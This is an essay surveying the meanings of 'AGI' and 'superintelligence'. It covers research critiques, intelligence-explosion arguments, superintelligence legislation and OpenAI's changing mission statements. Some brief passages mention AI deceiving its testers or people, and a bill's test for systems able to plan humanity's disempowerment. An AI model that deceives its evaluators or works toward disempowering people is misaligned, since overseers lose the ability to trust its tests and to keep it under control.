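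*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, uses the parody to defend talk of superintelligence. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, whichever measure of size is best. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. Similarly, historians can disagree about when Britain became industrialised and still agree that it was industrialised in 1900 and wasn't in 1700.

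These examples are easy because the measures agree. A jumbo jet is longer, wider and heavier than a person, whereas current AI is far ahead of people by some measures and behind them by others. The parody is therefore a better defence of "superintelligence" than of "AGI" as a label for the systems of 2026. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud. People can point at it from far away and be understood, but today's systems are inside it. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so a listener can no longer tell what a speaker means by the term.

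Even when used vaguely, the term once had some value. In January 2024, Willison's *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* recommended telling people that ChatGPT was "not AGI", so that they wouldn't confuse it with the all-knowing machines of science fiction. He thought the term's vagueness helped with this. His advice is much harder to use now that OpenAI's president welcomes people to "the AGI era".

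### AGI as a research goal

Researchers could agree on what AGI means and still be wrong to organise their field around it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. |
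| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck determines the goal, whatever its merits. |
| Generality debt | Developers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for. |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and experts in other fields have no say in the goals. |

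The trap of presuming value-neutrality applies to the concept of AGI as well as its use. Anyone who measures AGI has to decide which abilities matter, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they chose how much weight to give each one. A measure based on value judgments can still be useful, provided the people who designed it admit to them.

Generality debt is the most practical problem. An engineer can test a bridge for a stated load, but no one can run an equivalent test on a system advertised for any purpose. A hospital that wants to use such a system still needs to know how it performs on that hospital's patients, which can't be inferred from a high general score.

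The argument is weaker on how the goal of AGI affects research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that these problems exist, but they don't compare groups pursuing AGI with groups pursuing other goals. The idea of AGI wasn't what led AI researchers to chase top scores on image-recognition tests. They are also sceptical of the ARC puzzles, which they treat as one more benchmark for people to chase. Developers did chase them, but the contest also attracted entries using tiny networks that learned from scratch, the kind of variety that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

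Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to the objection that the field just needs better definitions of AGI. They agree that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus by setting out the disagreements openly. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, while research would benefit from many specific goals and more evenly shared computing power. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

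That goal is vaguer than any of the definitions of AGI above, and it doesn't help a researcher choose between working on robots and working on proteins. The advice to set specific goals is much better, and people can follow it without giving up on AGI. For example, Google DeepMind's plan to measure ten faculties separately gives researchers ten narrower problems. This objection is therefore mainly about how researchers use the concept and who funds the work.

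### AGI as a milestone

In an essay published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a future system might meet some definitions of AGI, but argue that little would follow. The scientists who built the atomic bomb could see it explode, and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would have no obvious moment of arrival and no immediate effect. Companies would still have to develop products, retrain staff and change how they work, which took decades with electricity and computers. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore not be "an actionable event".

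They say the same about danger, and distinguish capability (what an AI can do) from power (what its surroundings allow it to do). A model may be able to plan an experiment, but people decide whether it can order the chemicals. They argue that no level of capability automatically takes that decision away from people.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 partly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" rather than a contractual trigger. The announcement had no contractual effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. A similar announcement could have had one when their essay appeared, because OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft still contained the AGI clause.

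People can therefore attach rules to a threshold even if a system's abilities don't jump when it crosses it. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday because lawmakers needed a cutoff, even though a person's judgment doesn't suddenly improve that day. The word "adult" is vague, but it becomes useful once someone attaches a rule to it. Lawmakers also choose different ages for driving, voting and drawing a pension, which suggests that AI policy needs several thresholds too.

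Toner proposes some milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI with moral status. These call for different responses, so one word for all of them would be a poor guide to action.

The AI Futures Project also challenges the assumption that gradual change must be slow. It argues that change can be continuous and still fast, just as the side of Mount Everest is continuous but steep. People don't always wait for institutions to adopt AI, and the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can also use their own models for AI research immediately, without waiting for other industries.

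This last point is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent the resulting jump in capability. They expect other bottlenecks, such as computing power and real-world data, but concede that they could be wrong and that self-improving AI might have sudden effects. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

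In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with members of the AI Futures Project. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learns and adapts at least as well as top humans. Both sides agreed that the world would not be normal at all if such systems were built and deployed within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that some level of ability would transform the world, but they doubt that a laboratory could reach it without a long period of feedback from real use.

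Both sides also expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with most people still in jobs and AI not yet discovering new science independently. Their forecast of AI's abilities already looks too cautious, because AI had solved open problems in mathematics by 2026. Their forecast about jobs has held up better so far.

### AGI as a sales pitch

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), by a sociologist and a linguist, objects that AGI is a "vague signifier" that helps executives raise billions while avoiding accountability. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

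In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains why such promises can last. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but promises about a vague, distant technology are almost impossible to check now. Their vagueness also lets different investors imagine different benefits, and if one version fails, the promoters can describe another.

But a word can help sell a product and still mean something. Shops call food "healthy" because the label sells, and some of that food is healthy. Only tests can show what an AI system is capable of. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, was already a poor guide to what language models could do. It is a worse one now that the best model completes about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

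Their criticism of the promises is much stronger. Emissions are happening now and are measurable, whereas the claim that "AGI will solve climate change" comes with no system, date or method. That is a good reason to demand details from anyone raising money for AGI, but it doesn't suggest that very capable AI is impossible.

Governments still need some way to refer to such systems, because they can't put off all preparation until the effects are obvious. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, is for people preparing for "transformative AI". It uses that term in its summary and "AGI" in its title, so planners evidently have alternatives. An employment ministry would learn far more about what to prepare for from a plan for AI that can run a software company without staff than from a plan for AGI.

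## What "smarter than humans in general" means

OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Both "generally" and "humans" are ambiguous, so the phrase could mean that a system is better than a typical person at most things, better than the best expert in every field, or better than all of humanity working together.

The design of a new airliner shows how much these claims differ. Most people know almost nothing about wings or jet engines, so a system could outperform a typical person on both and still be no help to an aircraft manufacturer. A system better than the best expert in each field would outperform every aerodynamicist on wings and every engine designer on engines, which no person does. But designing an airliner takes thousands of people, who divide up the work and check each other's results, and a system that outperformed humanity would have to do better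 than the whole organisation.

A system with uneven abilities can also meet a standard that sounds harder before one that sounds easier. For example, it might outperform the best mathematicians and chemists but load a dishwasher worse than a typical teenager.

How well humanity performs depends on how people work together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Voting is a poor way to combine the knowledge of so many people, so his win doesn't show how well they could have played with better organisation.

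### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the best-known argument that machines would go far beyond people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a claim about the best individual in each field, not about humanity as a whole. He then argued as follows:

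1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

In the full passage, which Bookmate reproduces, Good adds that the conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still wanted people to build one, and organism.earth quotes him as claiming that human survival depends on doing so early.

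A machine that surpasses any one person might still be unable to design better machines, because nobody designs an advanced machine alone. A leading AI model is the work of hundreds of researchers and engineers, plus the people who make its chips. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still achieve less than all of them together. Many copies of the machine might close that gap, but they aren't part of Good's definition.

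Good also assumed more than he needed to. A machine skilled at AI research but not at law or poetry could start speeding up AI development well before any machine was ultraintelligent.

### Speed, copies and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence" for such a machine. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

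Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each of which has an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. *Speed superintelligence* describes a system with ordinary human abilities that works far more quickly than a person. *Collective superintelligence* describes a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current system. *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". People have this last kind of advantage over chimpanzees, since a million chimpanzees thinking a thousand times faster would still not prove a theorem.

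Suppose an AI system works at the level of a human expert, thinks 50 times faster and runs in 10,000 copies. Each copy does 50 years of expert work in a year, so together they do 500,000 years' worth. If they also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40, the total rises to 2.1 million years.

These totals exaggerate what the copies could achieve, because some steps in a project can't begin until others finish. Imagine a project that needs 1,000 years of expert thinking. Ten of those years form a chain in which each step depends on the one before, and a team can divide the other 990 freely. The project also needs a year of experiments that nobody can hurry, and thinking can't continue while they run. Leaving out the longer working week, the times are:

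| Workforce | Thinking | Thinking and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One human expert | 1,000 years | 1,001 years |
| One copy, 50 times faster | 20 years | 21 years |
| 10,000 copies at human speed | 10.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 10,000 copies, 50 times faster | 74 days | 1.2 years |

Adding copies can't shorten the ten-year chain of steps. Greater speed shortens everything except the experiments, so the 10,000 fast copies spend 83 per cent of the project waiting for experiments, compared with 0.1 per cent for the lone expert.

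No copy in this example does any step better than a human expert, so the system's advantage is in speed and numbers, not quality. The copies also share blind spots. If the original misunderstands a chemical reaction, so do the other 9,999, whereas 10,000 chemists who trained in different places would probably include some who understood it. Bostrom replies that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. The copies could spend their half a million years of work per year designing a better mind.

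### Why progress might not stop at human level

Human intelligence has limits that don't apply to machines. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and engineers don't face either constraint. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. The chip may need a vast number of those cycles to imitate what many neurons do at once, so it wouldn't think faster by the same ratio. But engineers can add more chips or make faster ones, which they can't do with the neurons in a brain.

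People can hold only a few things in mind at a time, and no doctor could read all the published research on cancer. Human expertise also spreads slowly, because each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training, while a developer can copy a trained model as easily as any other file.

Go provides a precedent for AI improving past the level of the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

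Games are a favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of them and get each result immediately. Mathematics is similar because a computer can check a proof. A hospital manager may wait years to learn whether a reorganisation worked, and can't rerun those years without it. So the precedent is a good guide to fields where results can be checked quickly and easily, but a much poorer guide to other fields.

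### Limits on any intelligence

People already do some tasks as well as they can be done. For example, no machine will ever be better at noughts and crosses than a careful adult, because perfect play is easy.

Other tasks are hard for everyone. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, the forecast stays useful for:

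T = 2 × log₂(largest acceptable error / error at the start) days

Reducing the initial error by a factor of 1,000 therefore adds only about 20 days to the forecast. A cleverer forecaster can make better use of the same measurements but can't recover details that nobody measured.

Mathematicians have also proved limits on what computers can do. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The time needed to find perfect chess moves grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. These limits would apply to a superintelligence too, but they wouldn't stop it from outperforming humans, just as Deep Blue didn't need to calculate chess perfectly to beat Kasparov.

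Experiments are a more practical constraint. A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whoever designs it. A better scientist might need fewer trials by choosing more informative ones, but could rarely do without them altogether.

Knowledge is also social. Much of the knowledge that keeps a factory running is in its workers' habits, and the only way to find out what customers want may be to ask them. Human intelligence may have evolved largely through people modelling one another and planning together, which makes it hard to separate a person's intelligence from the group's. A genius who grew up without books or colleagues wouldn't get far in physics. This is a strong objection to the idea that one isolated machine could outthink the world, but it is much weaker against thousands of copies that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can share what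 they know, because they would form a society of their own.

There is no reason for any of these limits to fall exactly at human ability, except on easy tasks like noughts and crosses. They are therefore better arguments against a machine that can do anything, or do it instantly, than against one far more capable than people.

### If each improvement is harder than the last

Good's "unquestionably" overlooks the possibility that improvements become harder to find. Suppose each new generation of AI does research *s* times as fast as the generation before it, but its successor takes *d* times as much research to develop. If the first generation takes *t* months, then generation *n* takes:

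t × (d/s)^(n − 1) months

Here are three cases in which research speed doubles with each generation (s = 2) and the first one takes 12 months.

| Research needed for each new generation | Months for the first five generations | Total for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last (d = 1.5) | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 3.8 years |
| 2 times as much (d = 2) | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
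| 3 times as much (d = 3) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 113 years |

Improvements get harder in all three cases, but an explosion still happens when d is 1.5, because research speeds up faster than it gets harder. When d is 2, progress is steady and exponential. When d is 3, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Taken literally, the formula with d = 1.5 produces infinitely many generations within four years, which is impossible. In practice, each generation would need some time that doesn't shrink, for instance to train the model. If that took three months, research speed could double at most four times a year. That would still allow a 16-fold increase every year, which most people would call an explosion.

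Chipmaking gives some idea of how quickly research can get harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI research were similar, d would be about 1.15, and an explosion would only require each generation to do research more than 15 per cent faster than the last.

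AI research may not be similar, though. Its experiments use a lot of computing power, so if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the supply of chips, each could run fewer experiments, which would reduce s. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his definition alone. It also requires research to speed up faster than it gets harder, for long enough to leave people far behind, and we can only find out whether that happens by measuring it.

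### The word in public documents

For decades, "superintelligence" was a word used mainly by philosophers and AI researchers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates.

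An introductory note to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, but both standards are well above most definitions of AGI. A system that only matched skilled professionals would remain legal under the proposed ban. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a developer could tell, before training a system, whether it would be superintelligent. Leaving this open probably made it easier for people as different as Bannon and Prince Harry to sign, but legislators have to be more precise.

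A few weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can count operations, so it can know whether its system is covered. But the count is a poor measure of ability, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition. According to Congress Docket, the bill's separate definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

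*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. The bill would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is almost exactly the usual definition of AGI, and some existing systems may already meet it. Two news reports, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), describe a higher standard, AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which would exclude a system that only equalled people. The difference matters because the bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years.

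The ban would also cover a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. A harness like the one from Zeng and colleagues can greatly improve a model's results, so a developer couldn't assume that a model was legal just because it did badly without one.

Sanders and Casar add a separate test of whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger that worries them, and it could cover a system that was brilliant at hacking and strategy but poor at everything else. But nobody could safely run the test by letting the system try. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. These are easier to test for, though existing models can already deceive people. Cappelletti reported that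 the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the word "superintelligence" a far broader meaning. The order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". According to the order, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new name better reflects the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

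The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order gives the term federal law's existing definition of "artificial intelligence", a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An email spam filter fits that description. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term and the same scope. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, but only Congress could write it into statute.

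A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore concern any AI system, while the Statement on Superintelligence concerns only systems that nobody has built. Officials use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that the State Department called an initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

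## OpenAI's mission and how its wording changed

OpenAI has called its goal "digital intelligence", "general-purpose artificial intelligence", AGI and superintelligence, and its documents from the same year sometimes use different terms. Some changes only updated the vocabulary, but others added or removed a promise.

### The founding post

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company in December 2015, in *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015). Its stated goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", and it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Brockman and Sutskever used the term "human-level AI" rather than AGI. They imagined systems that would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which is close to the definitions based on mental abilities.

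The founders started a laboratory before anyone knew how to build such a system because they thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They wanted a leading institution in place by then, one that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They were uncertain about the timing because AI had surprised researchers before. People once expected that solving chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be little more than a search through a huge number of moves. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

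The version now on OpenAI's website says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original said "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the post with that wording on the day it came out. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site a day later, so OpenAI must have edited the page afterwards. The original wording made danger a reason to limit who gets the technology. The edit removed that reason, though it may have been meant only to tidy up an awkward phrase.

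### Nine years of tax filings

American charities must describe their mission on a yearly tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. Willison notes that the tax authority can use these answers to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Aimed to "advance digital intelligence", "help the world build safe AI technology" and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
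| 2018–19 | Dropped the sentence about sharing plans and working within a larger community |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and "most likely to benefit" with "benefits" |
| 2022–23 | Added an adverb: AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except a mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

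The 2021 version changed OpenAI's own role the most. OpenAI had previously wanted to help the world build safe AI, but its mission was now to build general-purpose AI itself, and its goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology".

The 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, got the most attention. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" that was in every earlier filing. The article's own list of the texts shows that this is wrong. The filings began mentioning "safe AI" in 2016, but only those for 2022 and 2023 contain "safely". The headline also miscounts, since six versions make five changes. OpenAI strengthened its language about safety in 2022, then deleted all of it two years later. Gioino is right about the larger point, because 2024 was the first year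 in which the mission didn't mention safety.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". On this account, benefiting humanity is the mission, and building safe AGI is the main way to achieve it. A duty to do good is different from a duty to be safe, although they overlap, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit everyone. A drug company could say that a medicine benefits patients because it cures thousands and kills a few, but if the company had also promised to act safely, it would have to answer for the deaths separately.

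The 2024 sentence wasn't new, either. OpenAI had been using it in public since 2018.

### The Charter and its four commitments

OpenAI's Charter states the mission alongside the definition of AGI based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. It also makes the unusual concession that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. If a rival builds AGI first, OpenAI could still achieve a mission to *ensure* that AGI benefits everyone, but not a mission to *build* AGI, as in the 2021 tax filing.

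Four commitments follow. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty" (a duty to act in another's interests) "is to humanity". Under "technical leadership", it says it must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. "Cooperative orientation" means working with other institutions and sharing research, although OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less.

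The commitment to "long-term safety" contains the best-known promise in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It therefore pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

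The pledge makes sense as a way out of a race. Suppose two equally careful laboratories would each like to spend six months testing a system before going further, but each fears that the other will use the time to overtake it. If the one behind would join the leader instead, the leader can run the tests without fear of being overtaken. This works only if the leader believes the promise, and the wording makes it easy for OpenAI to avoid keeping it. OpenAI would decide whether the other project had the right values, whether it was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed, and a company that has fallen behind has a strong incentive to judge its rival reckless.

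OpenAI could also lose a lot by keeping the promise. If a rival just meets the suggested trigger and its chance of success is the same every month, there is a one-in-four chance that it still won't have succeeded after four years. OpenAI might have spent those years helping a project that never worked, and lost its technical lead. The commitment to leadership conflicts with the pledge to stop, and the trigger is the Charter's only rule for choosing between them.

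A rival could now plausibly meet the condition. According to Anthropic's figures from November 2026, its Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though one benchmark doesn't show that Anthropic is closer to AGI.

While the Charter was in force, OpenAI also had other versions of its mission, so anyone who asks whether it has abandoned its original mission has to say which text they mean. The tax filings kept the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return until 2023, although the Charter has no such phrase and anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a third version from the operating agreement of the company's former for-profit arm: "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The agreement ranked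 that mission above any obligation to make a profit.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) commits the company to publishing it. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists a similar condition, that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign warns that the pledge to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

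### "Generally smarter than humans"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI kept the mission sentence but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description is based on intelligence rather than work, and it drops the requirement that the systems be "highly autonomous". A system that gave excellent advice but relied on people to act on it might meet this description but not the Charter's. OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter's definition when it introduced the new one.

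In much of the essay, OpenAI argued for releasing AI gradually. It reasoned that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for AGI "in a vacuum". If people used weaker systems first, they could find out what went wrong while mistakes did little harm, and governments would have time to write rules. The alternative was to develop AGI in private and then have only "one shot to get it right".

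That is a good argument as long as weak systems have the same problems as strong ones. But a model skilled enough to deceive its testers has a problem that people would never have seen in a weaker one. Public releases also attract competitors. ChatGPT's launch "kicked off a growth curve like nothing we have ever seen" across the industry, as Altman wrote two years later, and more money and more rivals leave everyone less time to adapt. The release policy was meant to give society that time, but it may have helped start the race that worried OpenAI in 2018.

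The essay discusses restraint more than OpenAI's later statements do. OpenAI said it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to AGI, and would treat the risks as existential even though some people in the field thought they were fictitious. It supported independent audits before new releases, and said the most advanced developers might eventually have to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. It also said that safety progress had to speed up relative to capability progress, and that it would "significantly change" its release plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits.

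OpenAI expected progress to continue past AGI, which it called "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It thought a more gradual transition would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

### Five levels

If AGI is a point on a continuum, it would help to know how far along AI has got. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a five-level scale that OpenAI showed its employees in July 2024.

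| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation, like the chatbots of the time |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Help with invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organisation |

Executives said OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman noticed that AGI isn't on the list. It could be Level 5, since an AI that can run an organisation would have to do many kinds of work. But the organisation might be a small accountancy firm, and running one is far from doing most economically valuable work.

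The scale also assumes that AI will acquire these abilities in order, which isn't quite what happened. By 2026 AI had solved open problems in mathematics, which sounds like Level 4, while the best agent finished only about two-fifths of ordinary freelance projects, a Level 3 kind of task. Morris and colleagues' levels handle this better because they measure performance and generality separately. OpenAI's scale is easier to explain to employees, though, and describes what the company planned to build next.

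### Altman turns to superintelligence

From late 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more and more about what would come after AGI. Fortune (2024) reported on a September 2024 essay in which he said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Fortune calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is nearly fourteen, so by his estimate superintelligence might arrive between roughly 2030 and 2038.

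In January 2025 Altman went further, writing in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", at least in the sense it had traditionally given the term. He said the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which he didn't define. He said its tactics would change but its vision wouldn't. When OpenAI started, he wrote, its founders had no idea they would have to build a product company or would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

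A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally meant a system that could "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is a much lower standard than the Charter's, because "at human level" replaces "outperform", "many fields" replaces "most" work, and the requirement of autonomy is gone. In a footnote, he added that he wasn't altering the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. AGI seemed so close in early 2025 partly because Altman was using another word for the harder part of the ambition.

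*Three Observations* also helps to explain why OpenAI needed so much money. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by the same factor, for example ten. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His third is that the value of each equal step grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

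The conclusion depends almost entirely on that third observation. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and is worth $2 billion. If each step multiplies the cost by ten but the value by only five, then after two steps the model costs $100 billion and is worth $50 billion, so investors lose half their money. If each step multiplies the value by 20, the same model is worth $800 billion. Altman offers no data to show which case is more realistic. But if he is right about the logarithm, a laboratory that wants to stay at the front needs ten times as much money for each step, and it is hard to see how donations could have paid for that. The founders' promise to ignore financial return was probably incompatible with leading the field.

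By June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman was describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". He predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do real-world tasks. The results in mathematics have borne out the first prediction. He also suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he described as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

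### The principles and the plan of 2026

Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission sentence but uses the term AGI only twice, while the Charter uses it 12 times in less than half the length. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the new text as "Less AGI, more power question".

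| Subject | Charter (2018) | Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Work with "other AGI efforts" when serious problems need solving before going further |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible |
| Accountability | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" |
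| Changing course | No general policy | Update positions, and explain when, how and why |

Unlike the old pledge, the new commitment on other developers covers governments and international agencies and doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. But it doesn't specify what would require OpenAI to act, and OpenAI could meet it without ever giving up its own project.

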